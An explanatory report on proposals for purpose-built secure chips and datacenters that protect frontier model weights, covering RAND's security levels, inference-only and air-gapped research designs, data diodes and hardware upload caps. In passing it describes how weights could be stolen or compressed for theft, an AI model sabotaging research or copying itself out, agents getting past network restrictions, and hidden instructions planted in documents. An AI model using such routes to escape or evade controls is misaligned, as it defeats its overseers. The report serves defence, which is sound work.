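# Purpose-Built Secure Hardware and Datacenters for Frontier AI

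## What is protected, from whom, and why ordinary datacenters fall short

Purpose-built secure hardware and datacenters for frontier AI are still a proposal. The most capable AI models would run on special chips in isolated buildings, so that even the best-equipped foreign intelligence service could not copy them. Advocates want governments and the largest cloud companies to develop the chips and buildings together, because the threat goes beyond what a company normally plans for and the equipment takes years to design. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly shown a finished facility of this kind. Designs exist, and engineers have shown that some parts work. Governments have also long guarded classified information, but their methods would need adapting to buildings full of AI chips.

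### A file that works wherever it lands

A secure datacenter for frontier AI mainly protects the file containing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up most of a trained model and hold its capabilities. Accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs, compute the weights during training and use them each time the model runs. Many of these chips are in datacenters run by hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

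Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of weight theft by RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization. RAND singled out the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about making a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such a model needs that computing power, the training data and the algorithms, all of which a thief can do without. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. He also needs the model's architecture, which determines how the weights fit together, but he may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

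Nor does the stolen copy keep its manners. A model refuses dangerous requests largely because of fine-tuning, a late round of training that adjusts the same weights, and whoever holds the weights can undo it, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk on datacenters. The owner has no way to recall the file. This has happened already, though with models far weaker than today's: RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked for good, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. (Where a developer publishes the weights on purpose, there is of course nothing left to guard.)

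The defender's one real advantage is the size of frontier models, which take up terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorize such a file or pass it on in conversation, and that moving it out unnoticed is hard. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that the techniques and design know-how behind better models can leak through a chat, a conference talk or a glimpse of a screen. A stolen technique is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights are useful to anyone who can run them. Still, a datacenter that protects the weights perfectly could lose the techniques through its staff.

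### Where the weights lie open

Ordinary datacenters routinely encrypt weight files on disk and over the network, but this doesn't protect the weights once the model starts to run. An accelerator needs the unencrypted weights to compute the model's output, because methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are still far too slow for models of this size. So while a model is in service, a readable copy of its weights sits in memory, spread over many chips. An attacker who controls the computers hosting those chips, taps the cables between them or opens up a chip might be able to read the weights.

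The chip industry's answer is confidential computing, which means processing data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator and main software cannot read. Before sending a decryption key to a chip in a remote datacenter, the owner of the weights wants to know that the chip is genuine and has loaded the right code. In a process called attestation, the device produces a signed cryptographic statement of its identity and the code it is running. The signature is trustworthy only if the signing key stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can make a tampered machine appear genuine. That key belongs to the root of trust, the small hardware component whose keys and checks all the device's other security functions rely on.

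In mid-2024, the experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though RAND judged the technology nascent and not ready for production. It has advanced since, but commercial vendors still don't promise to withstand physical attacks, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from AI companies, government and datacenter operators. That exclusion is reasonable for a chip in an ordinary cloud datacenter, but harder to accept if the adversary can get its people hired there.

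Hardware can also leak information without anyone opening it. A side channel is an unintended physical signal, such as timing, power use or radio emission, that reveals what a system is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its standards and measures against leakage through such emanations. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, thinks that today's AI chips probably resist side-channel attacks poorly. This is uncertain because manufacturers keep their designs secret and independent researchers can hardly test them.

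Governments also use older protections, which concern the building more than the chip. An air gap means that a protected system has no connection to outside networks. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is an accredited space for handling classified intelligence, built to the US directive ICD 705, which sets rules for walls, doors, alarms and emissions. Commercial AI datacenters generally have neither, and an air gap would be impractical for a cloud business because its customers reach the model over the internet.

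IAPS identifies two more weaknesses that come from how companies build AI datacenters. An attacker can tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before it is installed, and AI datacenters depend on some components made in China. An attacker can also steal the model weights through the management network, a separate network that administrators use to control machines remotely and that is easy to overlook when defenders focus on the main one. Responsibility for defending against both kinds of attack is split among several vendors and the operator. IAPS concluded that the datacenters now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states, and that security features cost less, and sometimes work only, if the builder includes them from the start.

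Institutions that write rules have started to treat AI datacenter security as a separate problem. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another think tank, describes datacenters for training frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because so much value sits in one place. IAPS had complained that no security standard existed specifically for AI datacenters. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that the US standards institute issued in July, contains a threat and gap analysis with basic recommendations but does not set a standard.

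### Five classes of attacker

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level (SL) for each. The classes describe individual operations, so the same state's attacks can fall into different classes, depending on how much it wants the target.

| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching level |
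|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with few resources but real access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover | SL4 |
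| OC5 | The top institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5 |

An OC5 operation has ten times the staff of an OC4 operation and a hundred times the budget, about a billion dollars. RAND estimates that the top nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A model's owner therefore needs SL5 only if the model would be one of those few targets. GPT-4 very likely would not have been, because a billion dollars is several times what it reportedly cost to train. SL5 makes sense for models that a rival state cannot build itself, or cannot build soon enough.

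RAND defines systems at SL1 to SL4 as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Meeting the SL5 definition therefore does not guarantee that a facility will keep the weights safe.

To decide which defenses belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways of getting closer to the weights and asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed. The answers run from 1 to 5. A score of 1 stands for a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 for 20 to 40 percent, 3 for 40 to 60, 4 for 60 to 80, and 5 for more than 80. These are the rows that bear most directly on chips and buildings:

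| Attack | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 4 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Evasion of physical access controls | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Placing a candidate on the staff | 3 | 5 |
| Supply chain: services and equipment in use | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain: outside code in the codebase | 5 | 5 |
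| Supply chain: vendors with access to information | 3 | 4 |

These figures are rough estimates based on expert judgment in 2024, and most of the 32 people interviewed commented on only a minority of the rows. RAND called the result a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about less capable attackers, and side channels were among the most disputed items. The table counts an attack as a success if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if it was only one of many steps needed to steal them.

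The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with ordinary security. The exception is an attack that targets a particular defense, for which RAND told the experts to assume the defense exists. The experts' scores therefore imply that a top-priority state operation would cross an air gap around an otherwise ordinary company more often than not. The supply-chain rows are less applicable to a purpose-built facility. Two of them score 5 for both classes, but they assume a company that buys its equipment and code in the usual way. A facility that inspects its parts and restricts its suppliers should do better, though the scores don't show how much.

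If anything, the table is optimistic, because each score covers a single attempt. If an OC4 team has a 30 percent chance of crossing an air gap and a state sends five teams whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. That figure is somewhat too high, since real attempts face the same defenses and are not fully independent. RAND itself gave reasons to suspect that its scores underestimate the threat. Several of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that has already paid for its tools also spends far less on the next attack than their development cost would suggest.

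Attack tools are also improving. RAND marked seven rows as liable to change very fast, including social engineering and attacks specific to AI, but not the search for zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor does not yet know about. In May 2025, Thiergart reported that someone had used o3, an OpenAI model now well behind the frontier, to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel.

### What Security Level 5 asks for

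RAND's benchmark for SL5 adds a list of minimum measures to everything at SL1 to SL4. The weights stay on a completely isolated network, except when in production use. Hardware disables most communication, and very few connections into the isolated network are allowed. Engineers add noise and time delays to counter side channels, and the model takes the same time to produce every answer so that its timing doesn't leak information. Key components are formally verified, which means a machine-checked mathematical proof shows that their design meets a precise specification. A supervisor accompanies everyone who enters, guards routinely inspect devices, and overall protection matches what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented intelligence. Hardware and software come from inside the organization or from an extremely reliable source. There is no backup means of access, even if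 a lost key locks the owner out.

The list ends with eight independent security layers, up from two at SL3 and four at SL4. An attacker who can beat any given layer 80 percent of the time would have a 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, chance of beating all eight. These numbers are illustrative and not RAND's, and the result depends almost entirely on the layers being independent. If the same compromised supplier made parts for five of the layers, the attacker would face something closer to four. This is the simplest reason why an assessor cannot just count defenses, and why supply chains come up in every design.

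In 2024 none of this was available as a package. RAND stated that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice. Several items on the list still needed development, even though RAND had left out anything that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. The largest gap was in protecting models while they are in use. There are long-established ways to store a file in isolation, but it is harder to protect one that is used to answer questions all day. RAND recommended building a device similar to a hardware security module, which is tamper-resistant and performs operations with secret keys without ever releasing them. The new device would run a model without ever releasing the weights. Some of the work could take years, and completing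 all of it would likely require help from the national security community.

The argument for purpose-built hardware and facilities begins with protections that must be designed in before anyone orders chips or starts construction. Examples include a chip that blocks its own host computer from accessing its memory, and a building that limits what can leave through each outgoing cable. A developer can't add these to the datacenters it already rents, as it could stricter passwords or more guards.

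Some of the experts RAND consulted thought that the SL3 measures, done properly, would already hold off every class of attacker. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, special facilities are a waste of money. The case for building them rests on attacks that SL3 measures would not stop but stronger protections could, and no public evidence from a tested facility settles how wide that range is. The experts also argued at length over how many staff should have access to the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless that number drops to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

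Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) was more optimistic. It presents a design for a secure inference data center (SIDC), an SL5 facility that only runs finished models, and its summary says that owners can build one today with proven technologies. The technology has advanced, but the claim also covers a narrower task. An SIDC has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which rules out much of what a commercial AI company does with its models. RAND's claim is also about the component technologies, since it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step and no one has yet tried to build a complete facility.

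In the Task Force's draft, Thiergart and colleagues keep RAND's top attacker unchanged, an operation comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. But they widen the list of things to defend. Besides the weights, they include research code, inputs an attacker could use to poison a model, and outputs an attacker could use to imitate it, and they require integrity and availability as well as secrecy. Their main case is a company close to automating AI research, whose models are worth more when used internally than when used by customers. That is why the draft puts the weights in an isolated part of the network (the "Weight Enclave") while still trying to let researchers do their jobs.

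The wider list matters even if a rival state's models are nearly as good as the guarded ones, which would give it less reason to spend a billion dollars on stealing them. Thiergart argues that a close race makes sabotage more attractive, because a covert setback just as research speeds up could cost the leader its lead for good. This is plausible, though it depends on a forecast of how fast AI research will accelerate. It also means the facility must protect the weights from sabotage as well as theft, since keeping every byte inside may not stop an attacker who only wants to ruin them.

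### Where the developers stand

As of May 2025, AI companies did not publicly state which security level they had reached. That month, Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, while some others were much lower. She also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. RAND's benchmark forbids this from SL2 upward, so any company where this happened had not completed SL2. Her other example was Google, where an engineer had taken more than 500 documents on confidential chip design, even though many people regard the company as a leader in security.

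This is an informal estimate by someone who talks to the companies. It predates every model now at the frontier, and developers have had well over a year to improve. Later evidence is indirect. The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues lists OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO in its acknowledgments, with a note that a listing does not imply endorsement. Their contribution to a document about reaching SL5 is some evidence that the two developers are interested in it, but no evidence that they have reached it. The draft's goal is for developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

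## Choosing what the facility will do: running finished models, or training and research too

The owner of a planned SL5 facility first has to decide whether it will only run finished models or also support training and research. Running a finished model, called inference, means taking in questions and returning answers, and the software can stay the same for months. During training and research, programmers change code every day, large datasets arrive from outside, and researchers want to look inside the model. The decision therefore largely determines how many connections the facility needs, how often its software changes and how many people enter it. Ordinary AI datacenters avoid this choice because, as NIST notes, companies build them for training, inference and applications together.

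Research also gives spies more to steal. FAI counts proprietary algorithms and training data among the assets of a training site, alongside the weights. Because researchers can carry such knowledge out in their heads, RAND's study of algorithmic insights makes compartmentalization a core principle, which means telling each employee only what their task requires. This makes research harder, since researchers make progress by talking to each other.

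The choice also affects how the facility must be built. In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from the US directive for SCIFs. Which of those rules apply depends on whether the owner is worried only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, stolen algorithms or AI systems acting on their own.

Of the two main public designs, RAND's SIDC only runs finished models, while the Task Force's draft covers a whole research laboratory.

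### Inside an SIDC

Engineers begin an SIDC by partitioning the system into realms, separate parts with their own hardware and rules, so that an intruder who takes over one realm does not automatically control the next. A model service divides naturally this way. In its account of confidential inference, Anthropic distinguishes an API server, which receives a prompt and turns it into tokens, from an inference server, which runs the model on accelerators. Both must read the prompt unencrypted, but only the inference server needs the weights. Anthropic was describing a cloud service, not an SIDC, but the same split would let a builder keep every machine that deals with users in a realm without weights.

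Data then has to move between realms and in and out of the building. For this, RAND uses data diodes, devices whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. If a diode carries questions inward, even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends cannot send weights out along the same line. Answers need a separate outgoing line, which becomes the obvious place to attack.

RAND also wants formally verified protocols for traffic between realms. A protocol is the set of rules for which messages one machine may send another, in what form and order. Attackers often get in by sending a message the programmers didn't expect, and ordinary testing only covers messages somebody thought of. A machine-checked proof can cover every message the rules allow, provided the engineers specified the right rules.

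The software inside the realms stays fixed, which closes off one of the easiest routes of attack in RAND's 2024 estimates, where experts gave outside code the highest score for both OC4 and OC5 attackers. Having few updates limits attackers' chances to insert malicious code. RAND applies the same reasoning to features, which it keeps minimal and purpose-built from the first concept down to the circuits, and to people, whose physical access it restricts.

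RAND concedes that these restrictions keep the design from being generally useful, and recommends SIDCs for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. The stated aim is to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms and the inference data (the questions put to the model and its answers). This aim leaves out availability, the third usual goal of computer security, and RAND's engineering method helps explain why.

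### Starting from the losses

Comer and Young (2026) described this method in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides dated four months before RAND published the SIDC. Steve Comer works on AI security at RAND and, according to his RAND profile, spent 12 years supporting US government cyber operations. William Young has worked on security strategy with Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

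In STPA, a method from safety engineering, users name the losses they consider unacceptable, work out which system states could lead to them, and set a design constraint to prevent each state. They then draw the system as a set of controllers (people as well as machines) that give commands and receive feedback, and ask how each command could cause a loss if it were given wrongly, too late or not at all. Security teams more often start from threats, listing known attacks and choosing a technical control against each one. Comer and Young call the threat-first approach "tactics" and the loss-first approach "strategy".

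Suppose, for example, that the unacceptable loss is a foreign intelligence service obtaining a working copy of the weights. One dangerous state is a two-way connection to a machine that holds readable weights, so the constraint is to have no such connection. Remote maintenance violates this constraint, because technicians use a two-way link to restart and repair machines from elsewhere. A threat-first team would probably keep remote maintenance and protect it with passwords, logs and monitoring, while a loss-first team would ask whether the facility needs it at all. If users can wait for a technician to visit, the team can remove remote maintenance, along with the controls needed to protect it.

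Comer and Young applied this to an AI datacenter facing a state attacker. They wrote down the steps of the process and a generic architecture, aggressively cut unnecessary steps and features, and defined how the remaining controllers should behave and under what constraints. Then they refined the result and repeated the exercise. For much of this they thought of the datacenter as a factory, with materials going in and a product coming out, which let them make the main choices before committing to specific equipment.

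They settled five questions in this way:

| Question | Their decision |
|---|---|
| Availability | Users accept delays, and the service may be interrupted |
| Software and connections | The software stays as it is, and there is "no networking" |
| Type of design | Made specially for this one job |
| Goods and materials | Tight limits on the objects that enter |
| People | As few in the building as possible |

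The decision about availability probably makes most of the others possible. A service that must run around the clock needs technicians on call, a steady supply of spare parts and a way to fix software quickly. If users accept delays and interruptions, the operator can let in fewer people and objects and leave the software unchanged. Limiting who and what enters also helps against attacks that the experts in RAND's 2024 study rated among the easiest for a top-priority operation, such as getting past physical access controls or placing a spy on the staff, who could do less if staff rarely entered the building.

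Comer and Young decided on "no networking", whereas RAND's August summary describes limited connectivity and data diodes. Comer and Young may have meant only that the facility has no ordinary two-way network, or the design may have loosened between March and August. The difference matters to users, because without any links someone would have to carry the questions in and the answers out. RAND also recommends SIDCs for emergency response, an odd use for a service designed to be intermittent. SIDCs could still suit the planning and analysis that emergency agencies do in advance. An operator could also run several facilities so that one is always up, but each extra site would hold another copy of the weights.

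The evidence so far that the method works comes only from people who used it. Comer and Young report that it helped executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months, and they quote an unnamed executive who found it more systematic than the alternatives he had seen. They also concede that they needed subject-matter experts to refine the design accurately, and that a team departing far from the standard procedure needs a facilitator. Nobody has published a comparison between a team using STPA and a team using a list of controls on the same facility.

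The sharpest claim in the SIDC slides is that adding controls to a general-purpose datacenter has "limited upside". RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published three weeks later, lists 262 such controls, adapted from the US government's standard catalog, NIST Special Publication 800-53, to address 31 ways of attacking the weights. An organization could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. The two documents don't really conflict. A company can't remove most functions from a datacenter that already serves its business, so it can only add controls, and RAND's list is designed to stop criminals and insiders rather than top-priority state operations. The method in the slides is worth the effort when the facility hasn't been built yet.

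### How much flexibility to give up

A builder could go further than an SIDC. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, takes up RAND's earlier idea of a device that runs a model without ever releasing the weights. The design would put a full accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and limit its instruction set to the operations that inference needs, leaving no general-purpose command that an attacker could use to copy memory. The interface is the difficult part, because even a device that only answers questions reveals some information with each answer. Cryptographers spent decades proving what hardware security modules do and don't reveal, but no comparable body of work exists for AI inference, so limiting a facility to inference reduces the security problem without fully solving it.

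In the most specialized design, a manufacturer could fuse one model's weights into the metal of a chip that runs only that model. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, raises this as a theoretical possibility. Such a chip would need its own manufacturing process. MIRI doubts that the industry would accept it, because developers release new models often, keep changing how models are built and need hardware that can adapt to shifts in demand.

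The same objection applies, less strongly, to an SIDC. Its accelerators can load a different model, but a model with a new architecture might need new inference software, and the operator would then have to change a system whose main advantage is that it stays fixed. This matters little to an agency that is content to use one model for a year or two, but one that wants the best available model every few months would repeatedly have to verify its software again or skip the verification.

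A more serious limitation is that an inference-only facility runs a model trained at another site, where the developer may still keep the original weights and may be selling access to the model over the internet. An attacker will go to whichever copy is easier to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 30 percent chance of stealing the weights from the training site and, independently, a 5 percent chance of stealing them from the SIDC. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.70 × 0.95, or about 34 percent. A perfect SIDC would reduce this only to 30 percent, whereas halving the risk at the training site would reduce it to about 19 percent.

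The SIDC is still useful. It also protects the questions put to the model, which may be more secret than the model itself, and it prevents tampering with a model that a government relies on. If the developer moves the original weights into offline storage after delivery, the SIDC may be the only place where the weights are in use. But an owner who mainly fears theft of the weights has to secure the place where the model is trained.

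### A laboratory behind an air gap

Thiergart and colleagues address this problem, mainly for a company close to automating its AI research. They think such a company could exist soon, noting that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028 and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said current AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. Such a company would gain more from using its models for research than from selling access to them, so a facility that could only run finished models would be of little use to it.

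Automation also creates a new insider threat. A model that writes and runs most of the experiments could try to sabotage the research or copy itself out of the facility, either because someone has tampered with it or because its aims differ from its developers'. Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against this to overlap a good deal with those against foreign states, and they leave model-specific measures for later versions.

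Their case is weakest on commercial grounds. A company that puts its best model behind an air gap can no longer sell that model over the internet, and those sales may be funding its research. The company could accept the loss if internal use becomes worth more than sales. If that doesn't happen, or takes longer than the companies say, a developer would hesitate to switch to SL5 even with the buildings ready.

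Their layout has two levels. The outer level, the SL5 Network, is an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using models. It can span several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, with encrypted links between them. Every computer and desk on it must be inside a Red Zone, a hardened area that follows the SCIF rules.

The inner level consists of Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models' weights. All work that uses these weights directly happens there, which means training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal computations produce its answers). Enclaves run only software that the organization has tested and cryptographically signed, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them. Work that doesn't use those weights, including work with less dangerous models, happens in the wider network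 under looser rules.

Experiments that an AI system designs should also run in the wider network. The model writes the experiment inside the enclave, and the code runs outside it on a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges. This way, the model never runs code it has just written inside the enclave, where its weights are held. To use less of the capped outgoing capacity, the model could send out only a short plan and leave the programming to weaker models in the wider network.

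Dividing the laboratory this way makes very large training runs difficult. Each enclave must fit in one facility, no network may connect two enclaves directly, and any transfer above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. When a developer trains one model at several sites, the sites keep exchanging updates, which can be about as large as the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They suggest a speculative alternative in which the sites use reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts at a task, and synchronize once a day by physical delivery. They list as an open question whether long-distance encrypted links can withstand a state attacker, and they would reconsider the restriction if someone showed that they can.

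The rules on who may enter are also hard to reconcile with the promise of a freer outer network. Only people with the highest internal clearance, which is meant for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. But the whole SL5 Network lies within Red Zones. Read literally, the rules mean that a researcher who never touches the weights needs either a custodian's clearance or a custodian to escort her all day, which could hardly work for hundreds of researchers. A later version will presumably have to separate the rooms where people write code from the rooms that hold the weights.

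### Two requests

A government analyst wants the model to work out from two hundred shipping reports which vessels might be carrying missile parts. In an SIDC, her question and the reports would go in over a one-way link, or on approved physical media if the facility has no links at all. A realm without weights could prepare the text, and the verified protocol would pass it to the realm where the model runs. The answer would come back along a separate path. The slides by Comer and Young include a cryptic entry, "long-wire", which may refer to a dedicated line between the facility and its users. Such a line would let her work from her own office. She might wait minutes for an answer, or much longer if the facility is down. The model could not search the internet while processing her question, because the design removes the outside connections needed for that.

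The same analyst could use a model on the SL5 Network, but she would have to go there in person. She would sit in a Red Zone, with an escort unless she had the top clearance. Her reports would first go to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, where software would screen them for hidden instructions to the model and other attacks. Anything suspicious would stay in quarantine until a person decided what to do with it. Her question would then pass through an interface into a Weight Enclave, which might remove the model's intermediate reasoning before returning the answer. She could read the answer at the desk but not send it to her agency over a network. This would work for a few visiting officials, but not for a government department.

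It makes sense to screen the analyst's reports, because a hostile state can plant text in documents it expects her to collect. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. An SIDC faces the same danger, because a diode lets in poisoned documents as readily as harmless ones.

A researcher with new training code, such as a change in how the model learns from its mistakes, can't run it in an SIDC, because an SIDC doesn't train models and its software is fixed. She has to do the work somewhere else, and only the finished model can be brought in, presumably under the same restrictions as any other physical input.

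On the SL5 Network, she could try her idea at once, without a full human review, by writing the code outside the enclave and running it on a confined machine with a smaller model. If the results were good and she wanted to train a protected model this way, the code would have to be tested and signed before anyone could install it in the enclave. She could not edit it there, because the draft prohibits interactive coding environments inside enclaves. If the run failed halfway, she would have to correct the mistake outside and have the code tested and signed again.

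How much this slows a researcher down depends mostly on how long the testing takes, which each organization decides for itself. A company that tests for an hour would barely notice the delay, while one that tests for two weeks might lose a close race to a competitor. Interpretability researchers would be slowed down more than most, because they tend to look at something inside the model, change the code a little and look again.

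| | SIDC | SL5 Network with Weight Enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Running finished models | Training, fine-tuning, interpretability and internal use of models |
| Outside connections | One-way links in RAND's summary; none in the slides by Comer and Young | None, though encrypted links join the owner's own SL5 sites |
| Changes to software | Fixed software | Tested and signed code in enclaves; freer experiments on confined machines outside them |
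| People | As few on site as possible | A research staff, working inside Red Zones |
| Interruptions | Acceptable | To be prevented, since availability is a security objective |
| Analyst's query | Permitted, perhaps with a long delay | Permitted from a desk in a Red Zone, after screening of outside documents |
| Researcher's training code | Forbidden | Permitted at once outside the enclave, and inside it after testing and signing |
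| Best suited to | National security agencies, some emergency planning, pilot projects | A developer whose models do much of its research |

Neither design suits a company that wants to sell its most capable model to the public. The SIDC has too few connections for that, and the SL5 Network has none to the outside world. Such a company would have to either offer customers a model whose theft it could tolerate or run its best model in an ordinary datacenter, within reach of the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

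A developer and a government could, however, use both designs for the same model. The developer would train it in a Weight Enclave and carry the finished weights on encrypted media to an SIDC, where government analysts could use it without entering the laboratory. The draft uses encrypted media for large transfers between enclaves, and an SIDC needs a way to accept new weights. They would still have to agree on who holds the encryption keys during transport and what happens to the copy left in the enclave.

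## Limiting what can leave the facility

A facility that runs a model has to send out the model's answers, and any connection that carries answers can also carry pieces of the weights. Designers therefore remove as many outgoing connections as they can and limit how much data the rest can carry. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so with a low enough limit, a thief would need months or years to copy them out, unless he can compress them first.

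### Air gaps and one-way lines

An air gap stops attackers who work over the internet. They can't log in from abroad, and malware inside the facility can't fetch instructions or send them files. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit all external network connections for this reason, and they want the wireless parts of every device removed or disabled. The air gap works only if the builders know about every connection. A forgotten maintenance modem would bridge it, as would a management network that someone later links to a supplier. Staff might notice either one as an unknown device in an inventory or as traffic to an unfamiliar address. Malware on a drive that an employee carries in is harder to notice because it leaves no trace on any external connection.

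The term "air-gapped" is used loosely. The SL5 Network can stretch across several cities, so its traffic may run through cables that outsiders can reach. Thiergart and colleagues also describe Weight Enclaves as air-gapped, although code goes in and answers come out through controlled interfaces, so an enclave's safety depends on those interfaces. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes NIST's draft as recommending "sometimes physical air-gapping", partly to keep training sets untainted. An air gap alone can't keep them untainted, because the training data has to come from outside.

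In a typical optical data diode, the sending end of the fiber has no receiver and the receiving end has no light source, so changing the software can't make data flow backward. The receiving end can't confirm that anything arrived, so the sender has to number its messages and often repeat them. Gaps in the numbering show that data is being lost.

An inward diode keeps the weights from leaving along that line. An outward diode keeps commands from coming back in, but lets the weights leave as fast as the line allows. A facility with one of each, such as RAND's SIDC, lets data travel both ways again, so even with both diodes working perfectly, an attacker could hide instructions in a question and collect stolen data from the answer.

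Diodes also have to be genuine and installed in the right direction. A tampered diode that passes data backward would still work normally in the forward direction, so the operator would have to send test signals from the receiving side to detect the fault.

### A cap in hardware

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap the rate at which data leaves a Weight Enclave, so that the limit holds even if every other control fails and nobody notices the theft. In 2026, AI agents got past software restrictions on their network access several times. These incidents strengthen the case for a limiter that no program inside the enclave can reconfigure, though an agent could still misuse the capacity it is allowed.

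*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, is an early detailed proposal for preventing exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of data out of a protected system. Greenblatt proposed outgoing cables that physically cannot carry data at a high rate. Optical splitters would copy the traffic to several independent meters, some made by a different manufacturing process in case the usual one had introduced a backdoor. The meters would have no internet connection, and staff would read them from a display.

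Such meters would also reveal a faulty limiter. They would read above the cap if the limiter let too much through, and answers would pile up in a queue if it let too little through. The NIST control that the draft's cap is based on also requires regular exfiltration tests. Staff could run one by trying to send out a dummy file and timing how long it takes. Whether engineers can prove the limiter correct in advance is a separate problem.

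The cap is useful only if it covers every exit. IAPS lists covert channels among the routes weights could leave by, alongside the main and management networks. An attacker might encode data in the pauses between messages, which a byte-counting meter would miss. Redwood Research expected engineers could keep such leaks negligible, but perhaps only if the computers operating the cable stay uncompromised.

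A cap also does little to protect small secrets. At 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), 10.8 gigabytes can leave in a day, and 100 megabytes of training code could leave in under 15 minutes. A developer that also fears theft of its algorithms needs other protections.

### How long a theft would take

The basic calculation is simple:

time to leak = size in bits / outbound rate

A 2-terabyte weight file contains 16 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 Mbit/s takes about 185 days. Operators may find it easier to measure bandwidth in tokens. At 2 bytes a token, leaking the file would take about 580 days over a line that carries 20,000 output tokens a second, and about 12 days over one that carries 1,000,000.

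This assumes that the thief sends the file uncompressed. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) investigated how far he could shrink it. Companies that compress models need the compressed version to run quickly, but a thief can wait to use the model until he has decompressed it elsewhere and repaired the damage with further training. Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest entry in a codebook, and repeated this up to four times on the remaining error. They claim that 16-fold to 100-fold compression is possible with little loss.

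| Capacity of the outgoing line | Full 2 TB file | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens a second (0.32 Mbit/s) | 580 days | 36 days | 6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 12 days | 2 days |
| 1,000,000 tokens a second (16 Mbit/s) | 12 days | 17 hours | 3 hours |

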